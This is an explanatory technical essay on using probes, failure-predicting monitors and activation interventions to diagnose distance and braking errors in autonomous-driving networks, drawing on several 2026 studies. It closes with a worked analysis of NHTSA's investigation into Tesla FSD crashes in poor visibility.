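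Distance estimates from a network with random weights can be surprisingly accurate because the network still passes on much of the information in the image. For instance, a vehicle that appears larger in the image changes more of the network's activations. If estimates from the trained network's activations have a much lower error, training has made distance easier to extract.

With shuffled labels, the probe has no true relation to learn. If it still predicts the labels in the test set, the test set probably contains near-copies of the training frames. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a related control for language models, in which researchers train a probe on arbitrary labels to see how much of its success comes from its own ability to learn.

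### What the probe's answer means

Even a well-controlled probe can't measure a constant scale error. Suppose the network overestimates every distance by 25% and encodes the result as ln(1.25Z) = ln Z + 0.22. If a developer trains the probe on true distances, the fitted offset c will subtract the 0.22, and the probe will report the correct distance. The car may still brake too late because its planning layers don't make that correction. Observers couldn't determine this factor, k, from braking alone either.

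A probe can reveal errors that appear only under certain conditions. The developer trains the probe on ordinary vehicles and then, without retraining it, runs the network on a replica at 80% scale. The probe's distance estimate should be about 25% too long if the network relies on assumed width and about right if it relies on ground contact, as with the braking points in the track test. The probe can detect these errors in recordings, while the track test detects them only if they affect when the car brakes.

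A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about distance, but not that the car uses it. For example, a layer might have two activations, one for distance and one for time to contact. If the planning layers multiply the first by zero, they ignore distance, but a probe can still extract it perfectly.

The network may not have calculated distance itself. The distance Z to a stationary vehicle is the time to contact τ multiplied by the car's speed v, so ln Z = ln τ + ln v. If a network encodes ln τ and ln v separately, a probe that adds them will output the correct distance even if no part of the network combines them.

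A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, for several reasons:

- The developer may have chosen the wrong layer.
- The network may encode distance in a way that a weighted sum can't extract.
- The training set may contain too few distant vehicles.
- The developer may have lost the information when summarising the activations.

Many driving networks represent the road from above as a grid of activations. A vehicle 64 metres ahead activates one cell, and a vehicle 80 metres ahead activates another. If the developer averages the activations over the whole grid to get a shorter list, both vehicles produce the same average, and the probe can't distinguish the two distances. The network itself could still use the full grid.

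### Predicting failures from internal activations

Developers also train probes to predict when a driving model is about to fail. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether such probes need the model's internal activations. They tested LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from camera images, and VAD, an end-to-end planner. They counted LaneSegNet as failing on a frame if its lanes were on average more than half a metre from the true ones, and VAD as failing if its planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's over the next three seconds.

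Each probe was scored by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen frame without a failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information available to the predictor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| The network's outputs; for VAD also ego state and the driving command | 0.825 | 0.924 |
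| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The internal activations predicted failure well, but the outputs predicted it better. Adding the activations to the outputs did not clearly improve prediction for either network. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). When Advani and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027), so a small benefit remains possible.

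The choice of comparison could have reversed the conclusion. When Advani and colleagues also counted new collisions as failures, VAD's activations scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for ego state plus the command and 0.815 for the planned path plus the command. Either comparison alone would have suggested that internal access helps. But ego state, planned path and command together scored 0.900, more than the activations.

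The planned path is part of the definition of failure, since VAD counts as failing when that path differs too much from the human driver's. Advani and colleagues therefore also tried to predict when the planned path would touch the edge of the road and the human's would not. The predictor, which had no map showing where the edge was, scored 0.780 from the activations, 0.818 from the outputs and ego state, and 0.802 from both together. For passing within a metre of another road user, the scores were almost the same, 0.705 from the activations and 0.703 from the outputs.

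The LaneSegNet result also shows why a poor score from a weak probe is little evidence that the activations lack the information. LaneSegNet computes its lanes from its internal activations, so the complete activations must contain any information about a coming failure that the lanes contain. The probe on the activations still scored lower. Its input was averaged over large regions and then compressed into a few hundred numbers, which probably lost some of the information that a better probe might have found.

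The audit covers only simple probes on two networks, and its VAD tests were open-loop, so internal activations may still be useful for predicting failures. But it shows that a developer who claims that reading them helps has to compare the probe with a good predictor that uses only outputs and ego state, then test whether adding the activations improves that predictor.

### Warnings up to two seconds ahead

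*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports a more favourable result for internal activations. The researchers ran three end-to-end planners in closed loop on routes in the CARLA simulator. They trained a probe to predict, up to two seconds ahead, collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They split the data by route, with 132 for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing.

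The probe gives a risk score to each of the planner's internal elements, which represent other road users, the car itself and parts of the map. It then combines the N scores as

log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ)],

where ℓₙ is the score of element n. An ordinary average could hide a single dangerous pedestrian. With 99 elements scoring −3 and one scoring +4, the ordinary average is −2.93, which converts to a risk of 5%. The formula gives −0.52, or 37%.

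The researchers compared the probe with three monitors that don't read these activations. One measured how much the plan changed from moment to moment, and the other two estimated how different traffic would affect the plan. The table gives the best of the three results for each measure. To count warnings, they set each monitor's alert threshold to flag at most 5% of the frames without an upcoming failure.

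| Planner | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other monitor | Failures with a warning, probe | Failures with a warning, best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 50% | 51% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 73% | 57% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71% | 74% |

The probe ranked frames better for all three planners, but it warned of clearly more failures only for UniAD. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a car on the road, where it would mean about three minutes of false warnings per hour of uneventful driving.

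The probe worked reasonably well in unseen locations. On 220 new routes, its AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.923. With the alert thresholds from the original validation routes, it warned of 69–72% of failures on the new routes and raised false alarms on 2.7–6.4% of frames.

These results don't contradict the audit. The researchers trained the probe on recorded failures, while the monitors they compared it with calculated risk by methods fixed in advance. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from that training and not from the internal activations. Testing this still requires comparing the probe with a predictor trained on the same failures but given only ego state, the planned path and the command. Advani and colleagues found such a predictor hard to beat, though for a different kind of failure and in open loop.

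The results for separate parts of the probe make this comparison more important. On DriveTransformer, a version that used only the elements representing the car itself gave an average warning of 0.704 seconds, against 0.701 for the full probe. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.795 against 0.833, so the other elements helped to rank frames. But much of the information in the car's own elements may also be available from its speed and planned path.

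### Predicting a failure and explaining it

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 25 metres ahead and has not begun to brake. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 8 m/s², about the limit of its tyres. Anyone who knows the speed and distance can predict a crash, but can't tell from them whether the cause is a distance error, a late control rule or a guardrail. A monitor that raises the alarm at that point would correctly predict a crash in all three cases.

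A predictor can also succeed by recognising difficult situations. Advani and colleagues tried to predict when VAD's path would end up pointing more than 10° away from the human driver's. The driving command alone (turn or go straight) scored 0.795, because VAD seldom made this error on straight roads but often made it in turns. Within sharp turns, every predictor they tried performed close to guessing.

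A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 80% of frames are straight driving, with a failure rate of 2%, and 20% are turns, with a failure rate of 30%. Turns then account for 79% of the failures but only 15% of the frames without failures. A predictor whose only input is whether the car is turning has an AUROC of 0.82, but it can't identify which turns will fail or why.

Breaking a risk score into parts doesn't show what caused a failure. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the scores for other road users and for the car itself rose before collisions, while the map score rose markedly before rule violations. A car can only run a red light at a junction, for example, so the map score could rise because the car was approaching one, even if the planner had read the map correctly. The researchers describe these scores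 as associated with failure and say that finding causes requires interventions.

A distance probe is more useful than a risk score for explaining a late stop because it gives a specific distance that investigators can check. They can run the recording of the failure through the network and compare that value with the surveyed distance at the moment when braking should have begun. Suppose the true distance was 82 metres. If the probe gives 81, information about the distance had reached the probed layer, and the investigators should look at how the planning layers used it. If the probe gives 105 in the failed run but is accurate in successful runs at the same speed and range, a distance error becomes a plausible cause.

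Neither reading would be conclusive. The probe itself could be wrong if the failure happened in conditions that were rare in its training data, such as low sun. The investigators can check this by measuring the probe's error on other drives in low sun that ended safely. If it also gives 105 metres for vehicles at 82 metres on those drives, and the car still braked in time, the faulty reading doesn't explain the late stop.

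## Changing internal representations to test what the plan depends on

A probe can extract an accurate distance from a layer even if the planning layers don't use that information. To find out whether they do, a developer can run the network on a recorded scene up to that layer and alter the activations that encode the distance. The developer then runs the remaining layers and compares the new plan with the original. Researchers call altering the activations in this way an intervention.

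In the simplest version, the developer finds a direction in the space of possible activations that encodes a quantity, and shifts the activations along it:

h′ = h + αw,

where h is the list of activations, w the direction (often the weights of a probe) and α the size of the shift. If the remaining layers turn h into the plan P(h), the effect of the intervention is P(h′) − P(h). In a network that plans with distance, a shift towards a longer distance should produce gentler braking. If the remaining layers ignore that direction, the plan stays the same, however accurate the probe is.

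### Moving other vehicles inside the network

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim, Vinitsky and Kim, June 2026) applied this method to three kinds of driving model. One learned by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded human driving, and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, is an imitation-learning model that predicts the movements of many vehicles at once. All three used traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

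The researchers first trained probes to predict which cell of an 8 × 8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They compared each probe with one trained on the model's raw input, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. For the behaviour-cloning model, the scores stayed below 0.10. With the most training data, its probe scored higher than the raw-input probe by 0.06 at one second and by 0.02 at four. The reinforcement-learning model's probe also had an advantage of about 0.06 at one second, but none at four. Training had therefore made some information about other vehicles easier to extract, mostly about the next second or so. Probes for the behaviour-cloning model's own future position scored above 0.5.

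Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When only the test car was left, it went off the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. They conclude that the models rely partly, and spuriously, on the presence of other vehicles. The drop was smaller for models with more training data. The training scenes rarely contained a lone car, so an empty road may have been too unfamiliar. The test shows that removing vehicles affects the driving, but it doesn't show what information about them the models normally use.

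A further test examined the probe's signal in the seconds before collisions. In the behaviour-cloning model, the signal for vehicles close to the car was weak and diffuse two to four seconds before impact, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second. At 20 m/s, a car covers 20 metres in that second and needs at least 26 to stop, even when braking at 7.7 m/s². The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for a firm conclusion. The test compared these signals with the average over whole drives. Comparing them with signals from close calls that ended safely would show whether the late signal is specific to crashes.

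For the intervention itself, the researchers changed the early-layer activations g of one other vehicle:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σ wₛ.

Here wₛ is the probe's weight vector for the cell where they wanted the vehicle to be at future time s, and |S| is the number of future times. A second probe then decoded the test car's plan from a later layer. In some scenes, they moved the other vehicle's represented future into the test car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would improve.

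| Model | Plan adapted to a new conflict | Plan recovered after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The shift altered only the other vehicle's activations, while the result came from the test car's, so the change must have passed through the network's own layers. This is good evidence that the represented plan depends on the represented traffic. The behaviour-cloning model's plan changed route or slowed down in 24 of 28 cases, but sped up in only 4 of 15.

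The recovery cases matter most for diagnosing a failure because they test whether correcting an internal error repairs the plan, but there are few of them. The 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate are 25% to 75% for 8 successes in 16, 25% to 81% for 7 in 13, and 48% to 100% for 5 in 5. The researchers also gave other vehicles random positions. In some examples the plan did not change, but in one with SMART it began to zigzag. They present these only as individual examples, so there is no success rate for random positions to compare with the 36 of 59.

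The study provides little evidence about distance estimation:

- The models received data about each vehicle, such as its position, instead of camera images, so they had no distances to estimate from pixels.
- Each grid cell was 12.5 metres wide, so a vehicle could be 10 metres out of place and still be in the right cell. The grid also ended 50 metres from the car, and a car at 20 m/s may have to start braking well before that.
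- The outcome was a plan decoded by a probe, and no car drove it. The probe's output could change without any change in the steering or braking commands.

### Control vectors for speed

An intervention on a model's activations is more informative if larger changes have larger effects. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) found this pattern in three models that use past motion and a map to forecast where road users will go. To build a control vector for speed, they collected activations for fast and slow road users, subtracted one set from the other and extracted the main direction of the differences. When they added this vector to the activations, the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the vector's strength.

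The relationship between the vector's strength and the forecast speed became slightly more regular when the researchers built the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few active features. A strength of −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50%. In another test, they cut the speeds in the recordings the model was forecasting by about half. Applying the vector at −50 without retraining the model reduced the average error of its best forecast by 64%.

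Control was better in the model with the more accurate probe. In a model trained on Waymo's data, a probe identified the speed class with 94.5% accuracy, and a straight line explained 97% of the variation in the vector's effect. In a model of the same design trained on another dataset, the figures were 75.3% and 28%. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison is a reason for caution about interventions based on weak probes, including the surrounding-vehicle probes of Jeon and colleagues.

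The speed in these experiments was that of the road user whose path the model was forecasting, and the model received that road user's past motion as input. The result shows that shifting an internal representation can have a calibrated effect on a forecast. It doesn't establish whether the same is true of an obstacle's distance, which a camera-based network has to estimate from images.

### Interventions on models that use cameras

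Several studies from 2026 altered the internal representations of models that receive images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a planner with a single front camera. Increasing or decreasing individual features moved the planned path sideways or changed its curvature or braking, and larger adjustments had steadily larger effects. They also edited images while keeping the car's past motion and route the same, and found features that responded to traffic lights and stop signs.

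A feature that changes braking doesn't necessarily represent an obstacle. In the same planner, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the route and past motion accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and past motion, so a "braking" feature might mostly encode that the car was already slowing down. The planner is still a promising place to test for a representation of distance, because it was also trained to predict depth.

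In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied the layer just before the part of an end-to-end model that scores candidate paths. They set one feature at a time to its average over the dataset and measured how the scores changed. Suppressing features associated with mistakes improved measures such as collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance, which shows that the scores depended on those features. But a layer so close to the output may already contain a decision to brake, so a feature there can control braking without revealing what the network had perceived.

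Interventions can also change how a vision-language model describes a scene. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, made pairs of simulated images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They trained probes to tell the images apart, then added the probes' weights to the models' internal representations, or subtracted them, while the models described a scene. In one example, a person crossing a rural road disappeared from the description. The method did not work for the direction a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, which the probes had also identified poorly.

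Their probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but less well at 30 to 50. A car that has to brake from 20 m/s needs to detect the pedestrian from more than 20 metres away. The models tested were small general-purpose and driving-related models that answered in words, so the results are weak evidence of how well a dedicated planner detects a distant vehicle.

Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, came closer to testing a planned path. They used Alpamayo-R1, which writes its reasoning and then produces a path, on 50 synthetic lane-change scenes. They increased the weight that the model's attention gave to the parts of the image showing the vehicle ahead. When they applied the strongest increase tested to the last eight layers, the path moved by 17 centimetres on average, and by up to 140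 centimetres sideways in one scene.

Random variation could have hidden this effect. In a check on three scenes, two unmodified runs with different random seeds differed by 3.23 metres on average, about 30 times the intervention's effect in those scenes. Prasad and colleagues therefore used the same seed for each altered run and its unaltered counterpart. With no added attention, the two paths in each pair were identical.

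### Shifting distance by 10 metres

For a late stop, the most useful experiment would change the represented distance to a vehicle by a known amount and record the planned deceleration. The studies above changed vehicle positions on a coarse grid, speed, attention or learned features instead. A developer with a camera-based planner and a simulator could run the missing experiment as follows:

1. Create 100 scenes in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at a steady 20 m/s and is 60 metres from it. Vary the vehicle, the road and the light.
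2. Render each scene again with the vehicle at 50 and 70 metres. The plans for these images show how the network responds to a real change in distance.
3. Train a distance probe on other scenes, in which speed and distance vary independently.
4. In the 60-metre scenes, shift the activations until the probe's output is 70 metres, then do the same for 50.
5. Run the remaining layers with the same random seed as before, and record the planned deceleration.

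If the probe predicts the logarithm of distance, as in the previous section, the smallest shift that changes its output from Z to Z′ is

h′ = h + w ln(Z′/Z)/|w|².

For a change from 60 to 70 metres, ln(Z′/Z) is 0.154. A planner that brakes evenly and stops 5 metres short of the vehicle would reduce its deceleration from 3.6 to 3.1 m/s². For a change from 60 to 50 metres, it would increase its deceleration to 4.4 m/s². Few learned planners will brake exactly this way, so the plans for the real 50- and 70-metre images are a better standard.

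*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) measures how far an intervention moves a robot's path towards a reference path, as a fraction of the distance between the original path and the reference. The same measure can be applied to braking. If the real 70-metre image lowers planned deceleration from 3.6 to 3.1 m/s² and the internal shift lowers it to 3.35, the fraction is 0.5. A value near 1 would mean that the shift had almost the same effect as moving the vehicle.

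When no probe can decode distance, the developer has no direction to shift along. The developer can instead use activation patching, which means copying activations from the 70-metre run into the 60-metre run. Copying an entire layer would prove little, because the remaining layers would usually produce the 70-metre plan. The developer should copy only the activations for the part of the scene that contains the stopped vehicle.

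The experiment has four possible outcomes:

| Is distance decodable? | Does the plan respond? | Diagnosis supported | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The plan uses distance, or something encoded along the same direction | Whether the represented distance was wrong in the failed run |
| Yes | No | The information is present but the plan doesn't use it in this form | Time to contact, the control rule and other routes through the network |
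| No | Yes | The plan uses distance in a form the probe missed, or another cue that changes with distance | A more flexible probe; scenes that vary size and distance separately |
| No | No | The network may lack usable distance information at this layer | Other layers, and whether the plans for the real 50- and 70-metre images differ |

Theodoridis and colleagues make a similar distinction for models that answer questions about images. They call a failure perceptual if the necessary information is not linearly encoded, and cognitive if it is encoded but the model still answers wrongly. These names fit the last and second rows of the table only loosely, because a driving model that ignores distance may still brake well by using time to contact.

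A positive result shows that the plan depends on represented distance in these scenes. To explain a particular late stop, the developer has to repeat the intervention on the recording of that stop. In the previous section's example, where the probe gave 105 metres for a surveyed distance of 82, the developer would shift the activations until the probe gave 82. If this made the network plan to brake in time, and random shifts of the same size did not, an error in represented distance would be the best explanation. If the network still planned to brake late, correcting that error at that layer would not have been enough.

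Neither the probe nor this experiment can reveal a constant scale error in the network's distances, because the probe is trained on true distances and so corrects for the error. If the network represents every distance as 25% too long, changing the probe's reading from 60 to 70 metres changes the network's own value from 75 to 87.5 metres, and the plan responds just as it would to the same change in real distance.

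### Unnatural activations and shared directions

Adding a direction can create activations that no real scene would produce. The network's response may then be uninformative about ordinary driving, just as the lone-car scenes may have been too unfamiliar to show what the models normally rely on. Patching reduces this problem because the copied activations come from a real run, but they also reflect any other differences between the two images, such as the vehicle's apparent size. Adding a direction is more specific but less natural, so the developer should do both and check whether the results agree.

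*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses two further checks on vision-language models. It patches activations in both directions, from safe scenes into unsafe ones and the reverse, and it mixes the two sets in proportions of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. In the distance experiment, planned braking should ease gradually as the share of activations from the 70-metre run increases, and strengthen as that share decreases. A sudden jump at one proportion would suggest that the mixture had disrupted the network, although a planner with a sharp braking threshold could also produce one.

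The developer can also check where the altered activations end up. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) did this for a robot-control model. In steered runs that succeeded, the activations followed the average for runs that succeeded without steering. In steered runs that still failed, they moved only part of the way towards that average or returned to the pattern of unsteered failures. For the car, the activations in later layers should move towards those of the real 70-metre scene.

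One direction can also encode several quantities. Taş and Wagner measured the angles between their control vectors and found only 11.5° between speed and acceleration, and 10.9° between speed and the vector for changing a pedestrian into a vehicle. At these angles, a shift along one vector also moves the representation 98% as far along the other. A developer who meant to change the type of road user would also change its speed. Unintended changes can be easy to overlook in a description, too. When Theodoridis and colleagues removed the person from the rural road, a stop sign in the original description became a yield sign.

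Distance has the same problem, because a distance probe may only be adding the logarithms of time to contact τ and speed v. Suppose the network encodes the two logarithms equally strongly and in perpendicular directions. Shifting the representation along the probe's direction from 60 to 70 metres then raises both represented values by 8%, τ from 3 to 3.24 seconds and v from 20 to 21.6 m/s. The deceleration needed to stop just as the car reaches the vehicle is v/(2τ), which stays at 3.3 m/s². The plan would not change, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it didn't depend on the vehicle's distance.

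To prevent this, the developer can train a separate speed probe and remove its direction from w. If u is a vector of length 1 along the speed direction, the new direction is

w′ = w − (w·u)u.

A shift along w′ leaves the represented speed at 20 m/s, so raising the time to contact, τ, to 3.5 seconds increases the implied distance to 70 metres and lowers the required deceleration to 2.9 m/s². A test at a single speed can't show whether the plan depends on distance or time to contact, so the developer needs to repeat the experiment at several speeds. Probes for vehicle size, type and motion should give the same output before and after each shift.

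Random directions provide another control. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) steered a navigation robot's model towards reasoning in words before it acted. The steering vector produced such reasoning in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting, while random vectors did so in at most 3%. This control tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect, but not whether the steering vector represents the intended quantity.

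A matched control makes the test stricter. Prasad and colleagues compared added attention only with no added attention, and say they therefore cannot claim that the path responded to the vehicle itself. They recommend applying the same change to a patch of background, a second vehicle or scattered parts of the image. In the distance experiment, the developer could shift the represented distance of a parked car that is well outside the planned path. If planned braking changed as much as it did for the stopped vehicle ahead, the shift would be affecting something more general than the distance to the obstacle.

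### Other routes through the network

A plan may stay the same after a representation is changed because the same information reaches the planner by another route. Many networks pass information around a layer as well as through it. Qwen3-VL, one of the models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, sends image features from four depths of its vision network into its language network. Changing the distance information at one of those points would leave three unaltered copies. If the planner used those instead, the developer could wrongly conclude that the plan doesn't depend on distance.

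The remedy is to intervene at several layers, separately and together. In five of the scenes that Prasad and colleagues tested, adding attention to the vehicle in the first eight layers moved the path by 2 centimetres. Adding it in the last eight moved the path by 17 centimetres, and adding it in all 36 layers moved the path by 68 centimetres. A developer who tried only the early layers could have concluded that attention to the vehicle hardly mattered.

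An intervention can also fail to reach the part of the model under study. The written reasoning of Alpamayo-R1 never changed in these experiments. Prasad and colleagues logged every calculation that the intervention altered and found that it had reached only the part that produces the path, because the software ran the written reasoning through a different routine. The unchanged reasoning was therefore not evidence of robustness. In the distance experiment, the developer should likewise confirm that the shift was present in the activations the planning layers received.

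Changing the image can test what the plan depends on without using a probe. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compares the effect of removing an object with the effect of blanking the cameras, which shows how much the model's path depends on images. If blanking the cameras barely changes planned braking, the plan probably comes from the car's own recent motion, and it is unsurprising if shifting the probe's distance has no effect. If moving the stopped vehicle from 60 to 70 metres in the image changes the plan, but shifting the probe's distance at every layer doesn't, the network responds to something in the image that the probe's direction doesn't capture. The next thing to test would be how fast the vehicle grows in the image.

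## A worked diagnosis of Tesla's unexpected braking and low-visibility crashes

NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software for two opposite faults, braking unnecessarily and failing to respond in glare, fog or dust. The evidence made public so far supports other explanations better than poor distance estimation. Poor distance estimation could plausibly explain both faults because in mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar, which measures distance directly, and rely on cameras alone.

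### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened the low-visibility investigation in October 2024, after four crashes with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in use. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

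The suspected defect has become narrower. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) described it as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could mean a fault anywhere between the camera and the brakes. The suspected fault is now in the degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

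In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses. It then says that in each of "these crashes" FSD lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it. "These crashes" may mean only the additional ones, so the sentence doesn't establish that FSD missed a lead vehicle in all nine.

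Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The effect could be anything from an earlier alert to an avoided collision. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency is analysing six more incidents that may be related, and it believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

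An investigator first needs to establish whether FSD was driving in each crash. In its requests to Tesla, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began. A car at 30 m/s covers 450 metres in 15 seconds, and a driver could take over, accelerate and crash in that time. A crash can therefore meet NHTSA's definition without being evidence about FSD's perception.

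In a later crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not independently confirmed this. Until they read the car's logs, the crash can't be used as evidence for or against any theory of FSD's perception.

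### Six candidate causes

If the logs show that FSD was in control, at least six faults could explain a collision with a vehicle ahead in poor visibility:

| Candidate cause | Public evidence | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The images did not contain the vehicle | NHTSA says camera performance degrades significantly in glare and airborne dust, but gives no finding on individual images | The original sensor data, searched by people and by an independent detector |
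| The network missed a vehicle that was in the images | NHTSA reports lost or undetected lead vehicles, but not whether they were visible | Detection logs; a probe for the vehicle's presence; track runs with a soft target in glare |
| The network detected the vehicle but misjudged its distance | No published finding | Logged or probed distance compared with a survey, in clear and hazy versions of the same scene |
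| The software did not notice that its view was poor | NHTSA's main allegation | The degradation score and its threshold during the approach; error counts from Tesla's tests |
| The control rule did not slow the car for uncertainty | No published finding | Logged speed compared with visibility; a track run through fog with no obstacle |
| The driver received the warning too late | NHTSA reports missing and last-moment alerts | Alert times; trials of how quickly drivers respond to each kind of alert |

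Several of these could contribute to the same crash. Glare might keep the network from detecting a vehicle, the degradation detector might miss the reduced visibility, and the car might then keep its speed without warning the driver. Preventing any one of these steps might be enough to avoid the collision.

The first two candidates are easy to confuse because investigators may see a different image from the one the network received. Suppose a sensor records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the software that produces the viewable video shows everything above 3,000 as white. A vehicle at 3,200 against a sky at 3,600 disappears from the video, but a network that reads the sensor directly could still detect it. If both reach 4,095, the network can't distinguish them by brightness either. Investigators therefore need the sensor data as well as the saved video.

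Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the degradation that glare causes, according to the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the investigation. If this means using sensor readings before the software turns them into a picture, it could recover detail that processing removes, but not detail lost because the sensor was saturated. It would help less with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

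A report that the system lost or never detected a lead vehicle is direct evidence of a detection failure only if it is clear where in the system detections were recorded. In Tesla's network, the objects available for logging may be auxiliary outputs that the planned path doesn't depend on. NHTSA does not say whether it relied on these outputs, on Tesla's analysis or on the car's behaviour. Editing the network's activations to restore its representation of the lead vehicle would show whether doing so made the car brake.

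If the network never detected the vehicle, it had no estimate of the vehicle's distance to get wrong. A distance error is more plausible where FSD detected the vehicle and then lost track of it. Haze could cause such an error, because distant objects usually look paler and the network may have learned to treat low contrast as a sign of distance. Developers could test this by adding artificial fog to recordings with known distances. If the network's distance estimates increased as the fog thickened, haze would be distorting them. Developers who used a probe to read those estimates would also have to check that the probe works in fog.

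A track test can separate some of the other candidates with four kinds of run, in fog and in clear air, each with and without a soft target. Runs in fog with no target show whether the car detects the poor visibility, slows down and warns the driver. If it does none of these, its response to fog is faulty, whatever the network can detect. If it slows and warns correctly but still hits the target, investigators should focus on detection, distance and braking.

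### What a perfect distance estimate is worth in fog

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in fog that hides everything more than 60 metres away. A stopped vehicle appears at 60 metres. The car measures that distance perfectly and brakes at once, with half a second of delay and then a deceleration of 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 90 metres,

so it hits the vehicle at 19 m/s (68 km/h).

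If the car overestimated the distance to the vehicle by 25%, its estimate would be 75 metres. That is still less than 90 metres, so the car would brake at the same moment and hit the vehicle at the same speed. To avoid the collision by braking, the car would have to approach more slowly. At 24 m/s, it could just stop within 60 metres.

Better detection would help only a little. In fog, the contrast between a dark object and its background falls with distance d as e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility, so about 5% of the contrast is left at distance V. A detector that needs only half that contrast has a range about 23% longer. In this example it would detect the vehicle at 74 metres, which is still too close for a car that needs 90 metres.

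The same arithmetic shows why NHTSA is interested in whether the software detects the fog. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 135 metres to stop, or 4.5 seconds' warning. The vehicle ahead becomes visible only two seconds before the car would reach it. The software therefore can't detect the vehicle early enough to give a useful warning, so the warning has to be based on detecting the fog.

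Glare is different because the vehicle may have been visible earlier. If the network located a stopped vehicle 150 metres away and low sun then blinded the cameras for two seconds, the software could keep the vehicle's position in memory. Losing track of it would be a failure of memory as well as vision. Replaying the recording with the glare removed would show whether the glare mattered, but not whether better memory would have been enough.

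### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. The requests cover most of the evidence in the table. For each crash, the agency asks for the software version, vehicle logs, annotated and unannotated video, the planned path and the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asks whether the car had photon-counting or the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", one of two degradation detectors named in the letter.

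For both detectors, NHTSA requests the decision threshold and the counts of correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. These would show whether a detector was poor at recognising bad visibility or required too much evidence before it raised an alert. Other requests cover four time intervals:

- from when fog or dust first comes into view to when the software recognises it;
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
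- from first detection to an alert;
- from the alert to disengagement.

If the software took eight seconds to recognise fog and half a second to alert the driver, faster alerts would barely help. Better recognition wouldn't help if the software recognised the fog at once but waited eight seconds to alert the driver.

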